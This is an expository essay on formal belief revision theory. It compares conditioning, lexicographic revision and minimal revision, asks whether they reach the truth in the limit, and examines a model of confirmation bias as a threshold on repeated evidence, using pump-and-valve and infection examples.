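# Cognitive Biases as Restrictions on Iterated Belief Revision

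## Plausibility orders and three ways of revising them

Belief revision theory is the formal study of how an agent, such as a person or a computer program, should change its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts them. The subject took shape in the mid-1980s, when computer scientists looking for procedures to update databases and philosophers looking for criteria for rational changes of opinion found common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) dates the decisive step to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM model its name. Their model covers a single change. Iterated revision extends it to a sequence of evidence. The agent applies a one-step rule to each piece of information in turn, starting each time from the state that the previous step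 produced.

Most of this theory concerns how an agent ought to revise its beliefs, but the same formal tools can also describe agents that revise in a biased way. In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) restricted each of three standard revision rules in ways meant to capture confirmation bias, framing bias and anchoring bias.

### What counts as a cognitive bias

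Psychologists have no agreed definition of cognitive bias. Van Eyghen (2022) notes in *Cognitive Bias* that many have been proposed, and Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace several distinct uses of the word through the history of psychology. The best-known use comes from the research program that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started in the 1970s. There, a bias is a systematic departure from the standards of probability theory and expected utility theory, and so an error by those standards. An older use is neutral. Macdougall, writing in 1906, held that selective attention colors all mental activity, and he worried only about distorted evaluation of what attention had selected. A bias can also come from a sensible shortcut. Heuristics are rules of thumb that often work well but are not guaranteed to, so they sometimes fail in patterned ways.

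Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, go furthest toward the neutral reading. They define a bias as a violation of a symmetry standard, which leaves open whether the violation does harm. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk stay closer to the error reading, defining a cognitive bias as a systematic pattern of thought that distorts incoming information and usually leads away from rationality. But they also look for cases in which a biased agent does better than an unbiased one. We can build a formal model without settling whether the word "bias" implies error. The model specifies the restriction exactly, so we can then work out what an agent loses under it.

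### Worlds, observations and belief

The models start from a set W of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be that the agent considers. An observation is a piece of incoming information, represented by the set of worlds in which it is true. The description of a problem specifies which sets count as observations. An agent may be able to observe that something is true but not that it is false.

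Take a machine with a pump and a valve, either of which may work or be broken. There are four worlds:

- w: both work
- t: only the pump works
- s: only the valve works
- r: neither works

The observation that the pump works is p = {w, t}, and the observation that the valve works is q = {w, s}. Their complements are also possible observations, where not-p = {s, r} means that the pump is broken and not-q = {t, r} means that the valve is broken.

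A plausibility order ranks the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. Here x ≤ y means that x is at least as plausible as y, and x < y means that x is strictly more plausible. The order must be total (any two worlds are comparable), transitive and reflexive. For any observation p, min(p) is the set of the most plausible worlds in p. The agent believes p exactly when p holds in all the most plausible worlds, that is, when min(W) is a subset of p. Ties at the top allow the agent to be undecided. For example, an agent that ranks w and t together above the rest believes that the pump works and has no opinion about the valve.

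Suppose the agent's prior order, before any evidence arrives, ranks the worlds w, t, s, r from most to least plausible. The agent believes that the whole machine works. The order of the other worlds determines what it would believe if it had to give up that belief. Since t ranks above r, the agent will believe that at least the pump works if it learns that the valve is broken. An agent with the prior w, r, s, t would start with the same belief but conclude from the same evidence that the whole machine had failed. Dispositions of the form "if I learned this, I would believe that" are called conditional beliefs, and the plausibility order is a compact record of all of them.

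### Three rules

A revision rule takes a plausibility order and an observation p and returns a new order, written ≤' below.

Conditioning deletes every world in which the observation p is false. The new set of worlds is W ∩ p, and the remaining worlds keep their old order. Logicians also call this rule "update".

Lexicographic revision, or "radical upgrade", deletes nothing. It ranks all worlds where the observation is true above all others and otherwise keeps the order. In symbols, x ≤' y holds if and only if one of these is the case:

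- x and y are both in p, and x ≤ y
- x and y are both outside p, and x ≤ y
- x is in p and y is not

Minimal revision moves to the top only min(p), the most plausible worlds where the observation p is true, and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. If x is in min(p) and y is not, then x <' y. If x and y are both in min(p) or both outside it, then x ≤' y if and only if x ≤ y. Much of the literature calls this rule "natural revision" or "conservative upgrade". Boutilier designed it in *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs* to disturb an agent's conditional beliefs as little as possible.

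That <' sign denotes a strict ordering. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) include this strictness in their definition in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, but Papadamos and Gierasimczuk's printed formula omits it. Taken literally, their formula would leave w and t tied as most plausible after the agent had learned that the valve is broken, so the agent would fail to believe what it had just learned. They clearly intend the strict reading, which the rest of their paper requires.

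Each rule iterates in the same way. With no evidence, the order is the prior order. With a sequence of observations σ followed by one more observation p, the agent first works through σ and then applies the one-step rule to the result:

R(prior, σ followed by p) = R₁(R(prior, σ), p)

where R₁ is the one-step rule and R its iterated version.

### The pump and the valve

Suppose the agent with prior w, t, s, r learns first that the valve is broken (not-q) and then that the pump is broken (not-p). World r is the only one where both observations are true.

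| Rule | After not-q | After not-p | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | t, r | r | neither works |
| Lexicographic revision | t, r, w, s | r, s, t, w | neither works |
| Minimal revision | t, w, s, r | s, t, w, r | only the valve works |

Conditioning removes w and s at the first step and t at the second. Lexicographic revision moves t and r up as a block, then does the same with r and s. r ends up ahead of s because the first observation had already put it ahead.

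Under minimal revision, the first observation lifts only t, the more plausible of the two worlds with a broken valve. World r stays at the bottom. When the second observation arrives, the candidates are s and r, and s still outranks r as in the prior order. So s goes to the top, and the agent now believes that the valve works. It has lost the belief it gained from the first observation, though the second did not contradict it.

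This result depends partly on the prior order. The agent initially ranked s above r, so it held the conditional belief that if the pump is broken, the valve works. Minimal revision is designed to preserve conditional beliefs, and it preserved this one despite direct evidence about the valve. If all four worlds had started out tied, the same rule would have raised t and r together at the first step and r alone at the second, and the agent would have reached the right answer.

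### What the postulates allow

One might expect the standard rationality conditions to forbid such a loss. They don't.

Two of the AGM postulates matter most here. The success postulate requires the agent to believe the new information after revising by it. The consistency postulate requires the resulting beliefs to be consistent whenever the new information is itself consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the six basic postulates, since an agent may reasonably find some reports too implausible to accept.

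Lexicographic and minimal revision satisfy both. Conditioning satisfies consistency only if the evidence never contradicts itself. If the agent learns not-q and later q, conditioning first deletes w and s and then deletes t and r, and no world remains. Every statement is then trivially true in all the top-ranked worlds, so the agent believes everything. Because deleted worlds never return, conditioning is also good at keeping old evidence. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) distinguishes an "irrevocable" operator under which earlier inputs stay believed after any later revision, and conditioning shares that property.

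The AGM postulates settle only the top of the new order. As Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, explain, they force the new top-ranked worlds to be min(p) and place no restriction on the rest. For one revision that is enough. For a sequence it leaves the second step almost unconstrained, since the second step depends on the ranks below the top. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl filled the gap in 1997 with four conditions, which are easiest to grasp as conditions on the order. For a revision by p:

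1. If x and y are both in p, then x ≤' y if and only if x ≤ y.
2. If x and y are both outside p, then x ≤' y if and only if x ≤ y.
3. If x is in p, y is outside p and x < y, then x <' y.
4. If x is in p, y is outside p and x ≤ y, then x ≤' y.

Learning that the valve is broken gives no reason to reorder the broken-valve worlds among themselves, or the working-valve worlds among themselves. It may raise the broken-valve worlds relative to the working-valve worlds, but never lower them. Booth and Meyer interpret the fourth condition, in terms of belief, to mean that no piece of evidence can act as its own defeater.

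Booth and Meyer show that, of the two rules that keep all the worlds, minimal revision makes the fewest changes the conditions permit and lexicographic revision makes the most. The machine example has six pairs of worlds. The first observation, not-q, reverses the order of one pair under minimal revision (w and t) and three under lexicographic revision (w and t, w and r, s and r).

So minimal revision passes every test so far and still loses the observation about the valve. Darwiche and Pearl considered such losses a defect of the rule. Booth and Meyer retell Darwiche and Pearl's example, in which someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. As it comes closer, the observer sees that it is red. An expert then says that it is not a bird. The animal is surely still red, but after minimal revision the observer no longer believes that it is.

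Booth and Meyer therefore require the agent to keep the earlier evidence unless the later evidence, taken alone, would have led the agent to reject it. In the plausibility order, a world in p that was at least as plausible as a world outside p must become strictly more plausible. This rules out minimal revision. The mildest remaining rule, which they call restrained revision, makes the same change at the top as minimal revision but also breaks every tie in favor of the new observation. It gives the right result for the red animal.

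Restrained revision doesn't help in the machine example. The prior order w, t, s, r contains no ties, so restrained revision goes through exactly the same orders as minimal revision and ends with s on top. The added condition doesn't protect the earlier evidence either, because an agent that had learned only that the pump was broken would have concluded that the valve worked. An agent with this prior order needs a stronger rule, such as lexicographic revision, to keep believing the report about the valve.

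Whether a new belief *should* last is less obvious than it looks. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (Liberatore, 2023) illustrates this with two stories about a lost cat. In the first, Bruno believes that his cat has run out of a railway station. He hears meowing in the street, and then a station employee phones to say that the cat is inside. Bruno should still believe that he heard meowing, but minimal revision drops that belief. In the second, he hears nothing but sees a cat-like shape under a truck, which he takes to be a cat because he thinks his own cat is out there. After the phone call he has good reason to doubt that it was a cat, and minimal revision correctly drops the belief. Both stories have the same formal sequence (x, then y, then not-x), so no rule that uses only the sequence can give the right answer in both.

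Liberatore argues that minimal revision accepts an observation only under the conditions that the agent currently believes to hold. In the machine example, an agent that believes the pump is running takes "the valve is broken" to mean "if the pump is running, the valve is broken". This is a mistake if a mechanic has opened the valve and looked, but sensible if the agent inferred a broken valve from the lack of water at the outlet, because a dead pump would explain the lack of water just as well. A set of worlds alone does not record how the agent came by the observation, so Liberatore allows the input to be a conditional, which distinguishes the two cases.

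Lexicographic revision has the opposite fault: it gives too much weight to recent information. In another of Booth and Meyer's examples, a visitor to a wildlife park sees a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. A local says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer, and the visitor sees that it is not a bird. The reasonable response is to reject the local's claim and continue to believe that the creature is red. But lexicographic revision gives priority to the two later inputs, which together imply that the creature is not red, so the visitor must give up the initial observation.

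### Where a restriction can act

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk treat a bias as a restriction on the iterated revision process. This restriction can apply at three places in the formula R₁(R(prior, σ), p).

The first is whether the agent revises at all. An agent may leave its plausibility order unchanged after an observation and revise only if some further condition is met. For confirmation bias, the condition is repetition. An agent attached to the belief that the valve works does not revise after the first report that it is broken, but only after enough such reports.

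The second is the rule's input, a set of worlds. An agent may interpret an observation too narrowly. Suppose it hears not-q, which is {t, r}, but reads it as {r}, as if "the valve is broken" meant "the whole machine is broken". Under conditioning, t disappears after this one observation, and no later evidence can restore it, even if t is the actual world. Under lexicographic revision, t only drops below r and w, and later evidence can raise it again. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk treat framing bias this way.

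The third is how much of the order may change. The agent reads the observation p as it is but moves only min(p), the most plausible worlds that fit it. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk start from this idea to model anchoring bias, and minimal revision already works this way. The second and third places are more alike than the psychology suggests, because lexicographic revision by min(p) is the same operation as minimal revision by p, and they implement anchoring by passing min(p) to the rule in place of p. Mathematically, then, limiting the change is another way of narrowing the reading of the observation. The agent's current order determines this narrower reading, whereas a framing function can choose any subset of the observation.

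Of the three restrictions, only refusing an observation violates the success postulate. Logicians studied such refusals, under the name of non-prioritized revision, before anyone linked them to bias. An agent that narrows an observation to some non-empty part of it still satisfies success, but it believes too much. For example, an agent told that the valve is broken may conclude that the whole machine is broken, which implies that the valve is too. In selective revision, another form of non-prioritized revision, the agent normally does the opposite and accepts only a weaker consequence of what it heard. An agent that changes its plausibility order as little as possible satisfies success at every step, but the pump and valve example shows that this guarantees little about the next step.

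## Which revision methods reach the truth from a stream of evidence

An agent can satisfy the rationality postulates at every step and still end up with false beliefs. So it makes sense to also judge a revision method by whether an agent given enough true evidence comes to believe the truth and keeps believing it. The philosopher Kevin Kelly took up this question in the 1990s. On his Carnegie Mellon University profile page, *Kevin Kelly*, he calls it astounding that nobody had asked whether the rules proposed for rational belief revision are any good at finding true beliefs.

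### From learning languages to revising beliefs

Kelly took his standard of success from formal learning theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces to work by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and E. Mark Gold in 1967. Gold studied how a learner could work out a language from examples. The learner receives the examples one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds, or "identifies the language in the limit", if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes.

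The learner does not have to know that it has succeeded. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with an ornithologist who examines ravens one by one to find out whether all are black. A bold ornithologist says yes after the first black raven and changes the answer only if a raven of another color turns up. This method reaches the right answer whatever the ravens are like, but the ornithologist can never be sure that a yes is final. A cautious ornithologist, who asserts only what the evidence entails, never answers the question if all ravens are black.

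Kelly (1998) applied this standard to revision rules proposed by Wolfgang Spohn, Craig Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others, and found that a rule's learning power depends sharply on its details. In a 1999 paper, he described a defect he called inductive amnesia in the rules that follow minimal change most strictly. An agent with such a rule can learn to predict future observations only if it cannot remember past ones.

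In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (2018), Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets then asked the question for plausibility orders in general. The paper gives full proofs of results they had announced in *Belief Revision as a Truth-Tracking Process* (2011).

### What counts as success

A learning problem consists of a set of worlds and a set of possible observations. Either set may be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one by one. No two worlds make exactly the same observations true, because no evidence could distinguish between such worlds.

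The agent receives an endless stream of observations in arbitrary order. The stream is sound if every observation in it is true in the actual world, and complete if every observation that is true in the actual world eventually appears. A complete stream may contain an observation only once, which is a problem for an agent that reacts only to repeated evidence.

A method identifies a world in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, it ranks that world alone at the top from some finite stage onward. A method solves a problem if it identifies every world in the problem in the limit. A revision method is universal if, for every problem that any method can solve, there is a prior order from which the revision method solves it. The prior order can depend on the problem but not on which world is actual.

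Some problems have no solution. Suppose that a signal will sound either a finite number of times or forever, and that every observation has the form "it sounds at least k times". Given any method that gets all the finite cases right, we can feed it "at least once" until it answers "once", then "at least twice" until it answers "twice", and so on. The result is a sound and complete stream for the world where the signal never stops, and on that stream the method keeps changing its answer forever. If we remove the endless case, the agent can solve the problem by guessing the largest number observed so far.

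Baltag and colleagues adapt an exact test for solvability from Dana Angluin's 1980 work. Every world s must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of observations true in s such that any other world where they are all true also has a true observation that is false in s. Without this condition, an agent that guesses s might be wrong and never receive evidence against its guess. The endless signal has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its observations is also true in a world where the signal sounds exactly k times, for some large enough k, and no observation in that world rules out an endless signal.

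### Why conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal

Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal and that minimal revision is not. To prove the first two universal, they build a prior order from the tell-tales, ranking each world above every other world that makes its tell-tale true. (Their printed definition reverses the two worlds, but the proof works only in the direction given here.) They first add observations to the tell-tales to prevent cycles, since two worlds that made each other's tell-tales true would each rank above the other. They then extend the order to a total one.

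With this prior, conditioning reaches the truth. Let s be the actual world. Because the stream is complete, all of s's tell-tale appears after finitely many steps. By then the agent has deleted every world that conflicts with the tell-tale, and the remaining rivals all rank below s. The stream is also sound, so the agent never deletes s, and s ranks highest from then on.

On a sound stream, lexicographic revision gives the same beliefs as conditioning. It ranks the worlds that fit all the observations so far at the top, in their prior order. The worlds that conditioning would delete stay below them, where they don't affect beliefs as long as the evidence is true.

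An agent sometimes needs a prior with no most plausible world. Suppose that the agent must identify a whole number and every observation has the form "at most k". The right strategy is to guess the lowest bound so far. Now suppose that the agent's prior has a most plausible number, say 3, and that the actual number is 5. Every true observation ("at most 5", "at most 6" and so on) is also true of 3, so the agent never has a reason to give up 3. To avoid this, the prior must rank larger numbers higher without end, which leaves no most plausible world. Baltag and colleagues therefore count an agent as believing something if it holds in every world from some rank upward. A revision method is conservative if it keeps its conclusion when an observation agrees with it, as all three rules do. Baltag and colleagues show that no conservative method can be universal without priors of this kind.

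### Why minimal revision is not

The counterexample needs only three worlds. Suppose that a patient has infection A, infection B or both, and that a test can detect an infection but never rule one out. The letters here name new worlds and observations, not those of the machine:

- u: only infection A
- t: only infection B
- s: both infections
- p = {u, s}: infection A is present
- q = {s, t}: infection B is present

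If u is the actual world, the stream contains only p. If the prior ranks s above u or ties them, s always remains among the most plausible worlds in p, so the agent never settles on u alone. The prior must therefore rank u strictly above s. By the same reasoning about q, it must rank t strictly above s.

Suppose s is the actual world. Each p lifts u and each q lifts t, but neither lifts s. If the two results keep alternating, the agent's diagnosis alternates between u and t. If a single q is followed by p forever, the agent settles permanently on u, which is wrong. No prior order works for all three worlds, since any order that lets the agent reach s when s is actual fails when u or t is actual.

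The problem is solvable, because conditioning solves it from the prior u, t, s. The observation p deletes t, q deletes u, and only s remains. Lexicographic revision also succeeds. The agent already believes that infection A is present when p arrives, but lexicographic revision still changes the order to u, s, t, because s fits the test result and t does not. Since s is now ahead of t, q moves s to the top. Minimal revision leaves the order unchanged when the agent already believes the observation, so p has no effect and q moves t to the top instead.

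Baltag and colleagues call this property strong conservativity and attribute the weakness of minimal revision to it. An observation that confirms what the agent believes can still be evidence about the alternatives. If the agent discards that evidence, it won't have it when the belief turns out to be false.

The pump-and-valve machine fails in a similar way from the prior w, t, s, r. Suppose that r is the actual world, so that both parts are broken, and that the reports not-q (the valve is broken) and not-p (the pump is broken) alternate for ever:

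| Observation | Order under minimal revision |
|---|---|
| not-q | t, w, s, r |
| not-p | s, t, w, r |
| not-q | t, s, w, r |
| not-p | s, t, w, r |

The agent alternates between t and s forever and never considers r. This failure is due to the prior. If all four worlds start out equally plausible, minimal revision reaches r after the first two reports, and r remains the most plausible world whatever true report comes next.

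### How much minimal revision can learn

Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision solves every finitely identifiable problem if all worlds start out equally plausible. A problem is finitely identifiable if a learner can wait for enough evidence and then make a single guess that is certain to be right. This is possible exactly when each world has a finite set of observations that are all true in that world and not all true in any other.

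If the agent starts from that prior and receives only true evidence, the actual world is always among the most plausible. Any world that conflicts with an observation drops below the actual world and cannot return to the top, because later observations lift only worlds that are already there. The agent is in effect conditioning, except that it demotes the conflicting worlds instead of deleting them.

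The result covers all finite problems in which the agent can also observe the negation of anything it can observe. In these problems, any two worlds differ on some observation, and the agent can observe whichever is true, that observation or its negation. Since the true world has finitely many rivals, a finite set of observations rules them all out. The patient's tests fall outside this class because they never show that an infection is absent. Gold had already found that language learners can learn far richer classes of languages when they also receive negative evidence about which strings do *not* belong to the language.

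The earlier paper by Baltag and colleagues states that minimal revision is not universal even where negations are observable, but its four-world example does not show this. The observations in the example do not include their negations, and once we add these, minimal revision solves the problem from a prior that ranks all worlds as equally plausible. Baccini and colleagues cite Gierasimczuk's 2010 dissertation for the negative result, and their own theorem implies that any counterexample must have infinitely many worlds.

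Minimal revision can also solve some problems that are not finitely identifiable. For example, an agent may have to decide between two worlds, one where p and q are both true and one where only q is. If it starts out ranking the q-only world as more plausible, it will keep believing in that world until it observes p, though it can never be certain that p won't arrive later. Nobody has yet characterized the full class of problems that minimal revision can solve.

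### Which prior orders work

Universality promises only that a suitable prior exists. For finite problems, Baccini and colleagues work out exactly which priors suit minimal revision. Every world s must pass two tests:

- Some observation true in s has s among its most plausible worlds.
- If another world ties with s there, a different observation has s among its most plausible worlds and is false in the other world.

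For minimal revision to reach the truth, a single report must be able to place each world among the most plausible, and single reports must be able to break the remaining ties. Minimal revision cannot accumulate support for a world from several reports that each favor something else.

The prior w, t, s, r fails because r is never the most plausible explanation of either fault report. The only prior that works for the machine ranks all four worlds equally. With any other prior, an agent using minimal revision will fail to identify some possible state of the machine. Each observation is true in exactly two worlds, so a lowest-ranked world can be among the most plausible for an observation only if it ties with the other world where that observation is true. Breaking that tie requires the second observation that is true in the lowest-ranked world, and there it must again tie with the other world.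 The worlds it ties with are then also lowest-ranked, and the same argument applies to them, so all four worlds tie.

This depends on the available reports. If a mechanic could also report in one observation whether both parts are broken, the prior w, t, s, r would pass both tests. A report that both are broken would bring r to the top, and no later true report would displace it.

Conditioning and lexicographic revision place much weaker requirements on the prior, and the same priors work for both. For each world, there must be a finite set of observations, all true in that world, such that every other world consistent with the whole set ranks strictly lower. In the machine example, two reports are enough to rule out all other worlds, so every prior works. In the patient example, the prior must rank both single infections above the double one. If the patient has only one infection but the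 doctor starts by assuming both, the doctor will believe in both forever under any of the three rules.

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk used simulations to estimate how often this matters when the prior is random. They generated random problems with about five worlds and twelve observations, and supplied a sound and complete sequence slightly longer than the list of observations. Across series of 200 tests, conditioning identified the actual world in 94% to 98% of cases, lexicographic revision in 97% to 99% and minimal revision in 77% to 82%. Some of the problems had no solution, so even a universal method could not score 100%. Conditioning and lexicographic revision have the same top-ranked worlds on true evidence, so the small gap between them can't reflect a difference in learning power. The theory does predict the larger gap between these two methods and minimal revision. Minimal revision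 probably did as well as it did because, with twelve observations about five worlds, most worlds have a report that favors them.

### What false observations do

So far we have assumed that every observation is true. Baltag and colleagues relax this assumption with fair streams, which are complete but may contain finitely many false observations, as long as the negation of each one appears later. This definition makes sense only if the agent can observe negations.

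Suppose the actual world is t, where the pump works and the valve is broken, and all four worlds start tied. The agent first receives two false reports, q (the valve works) and not-p (the pump is broken). It then receives the correction p, followed by not-q forever. In the table, braces mark ties.

| Rule | After q | After not-p | After p | After not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | {w, s} | s | no world left | no world left |
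| Lexicographic revision | {w, s}, {t, r} | s, r, w, t | w, t, s, r | t, r, w, s |
| Minimal revision | {w, s}, {t, r} | s, w, {t, r} | w, s, {t, r} | {t, r}, w, s |

Conditioning deletes the actual world at the first error in the evidence and can never restore it. This happens with any prior, so conditioning is no longer universal once errors are possible.

Minimal revision ends with t and r tied, so the agent correctly believes that the valve is broken but never forms an opinion about the pump. The false report about the valve had already put w above t when the agent learned that the pump works, so that second report lifted only w. Further reports of not-q change nothing. The all-tied prior was the only one that worked for the machine with true evidence, and a fair stream may contain no errors. Baccini and colleagues therefore conclude that no prior lets minimal revision solve this problem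 on fair streams.

Lexicographic revision settles on t, and Baltag and colleagues prove that it remains universal on fair streams. A corrected error has no lasting effect on the order, because the ranking of two worlds depends on the most recent observation on which they differ. Any two worlds that differ on q also differ on not-q, so once not-q has arrived, the earlier report of q no longer affects their ranking. The agent doesn't need an unusual prior either. When negations are observable, it can start by ranking the worlds first, second, third and so on. Only finitely many worlds then rank above the true one, and the evidence eventually demotes them all.

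The guarantee depends on errors being corrected after they occur. Suppose the agent hears p and not-q, then the false report q, and after that only p. Lexicographic revision gives the newest report priority however many earlier reports contradict it. Every true observation has appeared, but the last report about the valve was false, so the agent keeps ranking w as most plausible for ever. An agent that systematically misreads what it observes may never receive the correction it needs.

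### What the limit leaves out

Identification in the limit sets no deadline. An agent could insist for the first million observations that the whole machine works, while recording them all, then condition on that record and still meet the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this tradition with Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which tolerates a small error and a small chance of failure, and so makes it possible to calculate how many examples are enough.

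The standard also does not penalize an agent for changing its mind, as long as it eventually stops. In his later work on Ockham's razor, which he outlines on his Carnegie Mellon University page, Kelly takes these changes into account by looking for the methods that need the fewest revisions in the worst case.

Baccini and colleagues also ignore limits on computation in their proofs. A machine with twenty parts, each either working or broken, has more than a million possible states, and lexicographic revision has to keep all of them in order. They describe minimal revision as much simpler, which could make it attractive where it is reliable enough.

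The standard also treats all failures alike. After the fair stream above, neither the agent that used minimal revision nor the agent that used conditioning has identified t. But the first holds only true beliefs and lacks only one other true belief, while the second has no worlds left and believes everything. When both parts were broken, the agent that alternated between s and t was always right about one part and wrong about the other. It never found the actual world, but from the first report onward it correctly believed that the machine needed repair.

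## Confirmation bias as a threshold on repeated contrary evidence

Conditioning and lexicographic revision reach the truth because the agent responds to every observation, even one that arrives only once. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model an agent with confirmation bias as one that leaves its plausibility order unchanged until it has received the same observation often enough.

### The stubbornness function

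The model adds a stubbornness function D, which assigns a whole number to every set of worlds. D(q) is the number of times an agent must hear not-q before it reacts. If q is "the valve works" and D(q) = 3, an agent that believes q will ignore the first two reports that the valve is broken. D is above 1 for propositions that matter to the agent. An unbiased agent has D = 1 everywhere.

The biased version of a revision rule R₁ works as follows. When an observation p arrives after a sequence σ:

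- If p has now occurred at least D(not-p) times, the agent applies R₁ to its current order.
- Otherwise, the agent keeps its current order.

The printed definition differs only in that it compares D(not-p) with the number of times p occurs in σ, which leaves out the occurrence that has just arrived. An agent with D = 1 everywhere would then ignore the first report of every proposition, but Papadamos and Gierasimczuk describe such an agent as revising instantly. Counting the current observation, as above, makes the definition match their description.

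The count never goes down, so once p has reached its threshold, the agent revises by p every time it arrives, however much evidence for not-p has come in between. The threshold applies only to exact repetitions, so ten different observations that each imply a broken valve count as ten first occurrences.

### What the threshold costs

To see that the threshold reduces learning power, take the pump-and-valve machine and set D = 2 for every set of worlds. Consider two streams:

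- not-q once, then p for ever
- q once, then p for ever

The first stream is sound and complete for world t, where the pump works and the valve is broken. The second stream is sound and complete for w, where both work. Only the opening report distinguishes them, and the agent ignores it because it is never repeated. The agent also ignores the first p, then revises by p at every later step. So it goes through the same orders on both streams and ends with the same belief, which can't be correct in both worlds.

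The argument doesn't depend on the prior order or the revision rule, so it applies to all three biased methods and to every prior. All three unbiased methods solve the problem if the four worlds start out tied. Biased conditioning and biased lexicographic revision are therefore not universal.

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk reach the same conclusion, but their proof needs repair. It relies on a stream that contains each true observation exactly once, on which an agent with D = 2 would never revise. No such stream exists, because a stream is endless and only two observations are true in each world of the machine. At least one of them must recur.

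As long as the evidence is true, the threshold doesn't allow an agent to solve any problem that the unbiased rule can't solve. Suppose that the biased version of a rule solves some problem from a certain prior. Take any sound and complete stream for any world in the problem, and where an observation p first occurs, write it D(not-p) times in a row. The padded stream is still sound and complete, so the biased agent identifies the actual world on it. That agent ignores every copy before the last, revises on the last one, and from then on responds to p whenever it appears. Apart from the pauses, it goes through the same orders as an unbiased agent on the original stream. So the unbiased agent also identifies the actual world from the same prior.

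This argument again works for any revision rule. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk assume in their own argument that a biased agent can settle on a world only after the stream has contradicted every rival. The stream doesn't always have to do so, because a rival may already rank lower in the prior. In the example of the two infections, a patient with only infection A never produces a test result that rules out having both.

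The loss in the machine example depends on the agent being stubborn in both directions. Suppose instead that it needs two reports to accept that the valve is broken but only one to accept anything else. With conditioning or lexicographic revision, it can still identify all four worlds if its prior ranks t above w and r above s. With that prior, it starts out believing that the valve is broken, so it loses nothing by ignoring a report of a broken valve, and one report that the valve works is enough to change its mind. But its stubbornness protects the belief that the valve works, which it doesn't hold at the start. If it starts out believing that the whole machine works, as someone with confirmation bias in favor of the valve might, a single report of a broken valve followed by endless reports of p leaves it permanently wrong.

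### Streams that repeat the evidence

The harm disappears if every true observation recurs infinitely often. Learning theorists call a sound and complete stream of this kind "fat". An agent with a threshold ignores only finitely many occurrences of each observation, so deleting those from a fat stream still leaves infinitely many occurrences of every true observation. The remaining stream is therefore sound and complete, and the biased agent treats it exactly as an unbiased agent would. If a rule can solve a problem, its biased version can solve it on fat streams from the same prior.

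Fat streams were originally used to study learners with limited memory. *Variants of iterative learning* considers learners that see one item at a time and remember only their latest hypothesis. A fat stream keeps the relevant information available to them at all times. A stubborn agent benefits for a similar reason, since it gets another chance to accept information it refused earlier, just as a forgetful learner gets another chance to use information it lost.

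That chance may take a long time to come. If an observation arrives with probability 1/m at each step, its Dth arrival comes after D × m steps on average. An agent that needs five reports of an observation that arrives once in a hundred steps on average will therefore wait about 500 steps before it reacts. The wait is longer if several observations must reach their thresholds. Suppose t is the actual world in the machine example, all worlds start tied, and p and not-q are equally likely at each step. An unbiased agent takes three steps on average to hear both, while an agent with D = 2 takes five and a half to hear both twice.

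A threshold can also help when the evidence contains errors, which normally ruin conditioning. In the earlier example, t is actual and the agent first receives two false reports, q and not-p. If p and not-q then alternate forever, an agent that conditions with D = 2 ignores both errors and ends up with t alone. In general, conditioning is safe if every false observation occurs fewer times than its threshold and every true one keeps recurring. But the agent would have to know in advance how many times an error can repeat. If errors continue at even a low rate, the count of each false observation eventually reaches any threshold, and the agent deletes the actual world.

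### How the biased agents did in simulations

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk tested confirmation, framing and anchoring bias on the random problems described earlier, which have about five worlds and twelve possible observations. Their program gives every method, biased or unbiased, a sequence only two to four items longer than the number of possible observations.

For confirmation bias, the program drew each stubbornness value at random from 1 to 5. The biased methods did worse than the unbiased ones, and Papadamos and Gierasimczuk conclude that biased methods in general are "by far less reliable".

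The design makes a large drop almost inevitable, because the sequences are too short for much repetition. Suppose that six of the twelve observations are true in the actual world and that the sequence has fifteen items. Each true observation must appear once, which leaves nine places for repeats. If random choices among the six fill these places, the chances that a given true observation reaches each threshold are:

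| Threshold | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 5% |

With thresholds spread evenly from 1 to 5, the agent responds to about half of the true observations and never to the rest. If the program follows the printed definition, every threshold is effectively one higher, and the share it responds to falls to about 30%.

We can use this to roughly estimate the success rate for conditioning. We assume that each true observation has a one-half chance of ruling out each rival world, and that the prior is a random order without ties. If all six observations count, the agent identifies the actual world about 97% of the time, which is within the 94% to 98% reported for unbiased conditioning. If each observation has an even chance of counting, the rate drops to about 74%, and under the printed definition to about 55%.

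Most of these failures would be delays rather than permanent losses. When six observations are equally likely, an observation with a threshold of 5 takes 30 steps on average to count, which is twice the length of the whole sequence. The same agents would do much better on sequences of 100 items. The simulations therefore mainly measure how slowly a stubborn agent learns, whereas the proof concerns a decisive observation that never recurs.

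### How well the rule fits confirmation bias

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk start from a list by Hahn and Harris, who divide confirmation bias into four tendencies: letting one's hypothesis dictate how one seeks information, failing to look for evidence that could falsify it, holding on to a belief once formed, and being overconfident in it. The model leaves out the first tendency because its agents receive a stream of information whose contents they cannot control. The model mainly captures the third.

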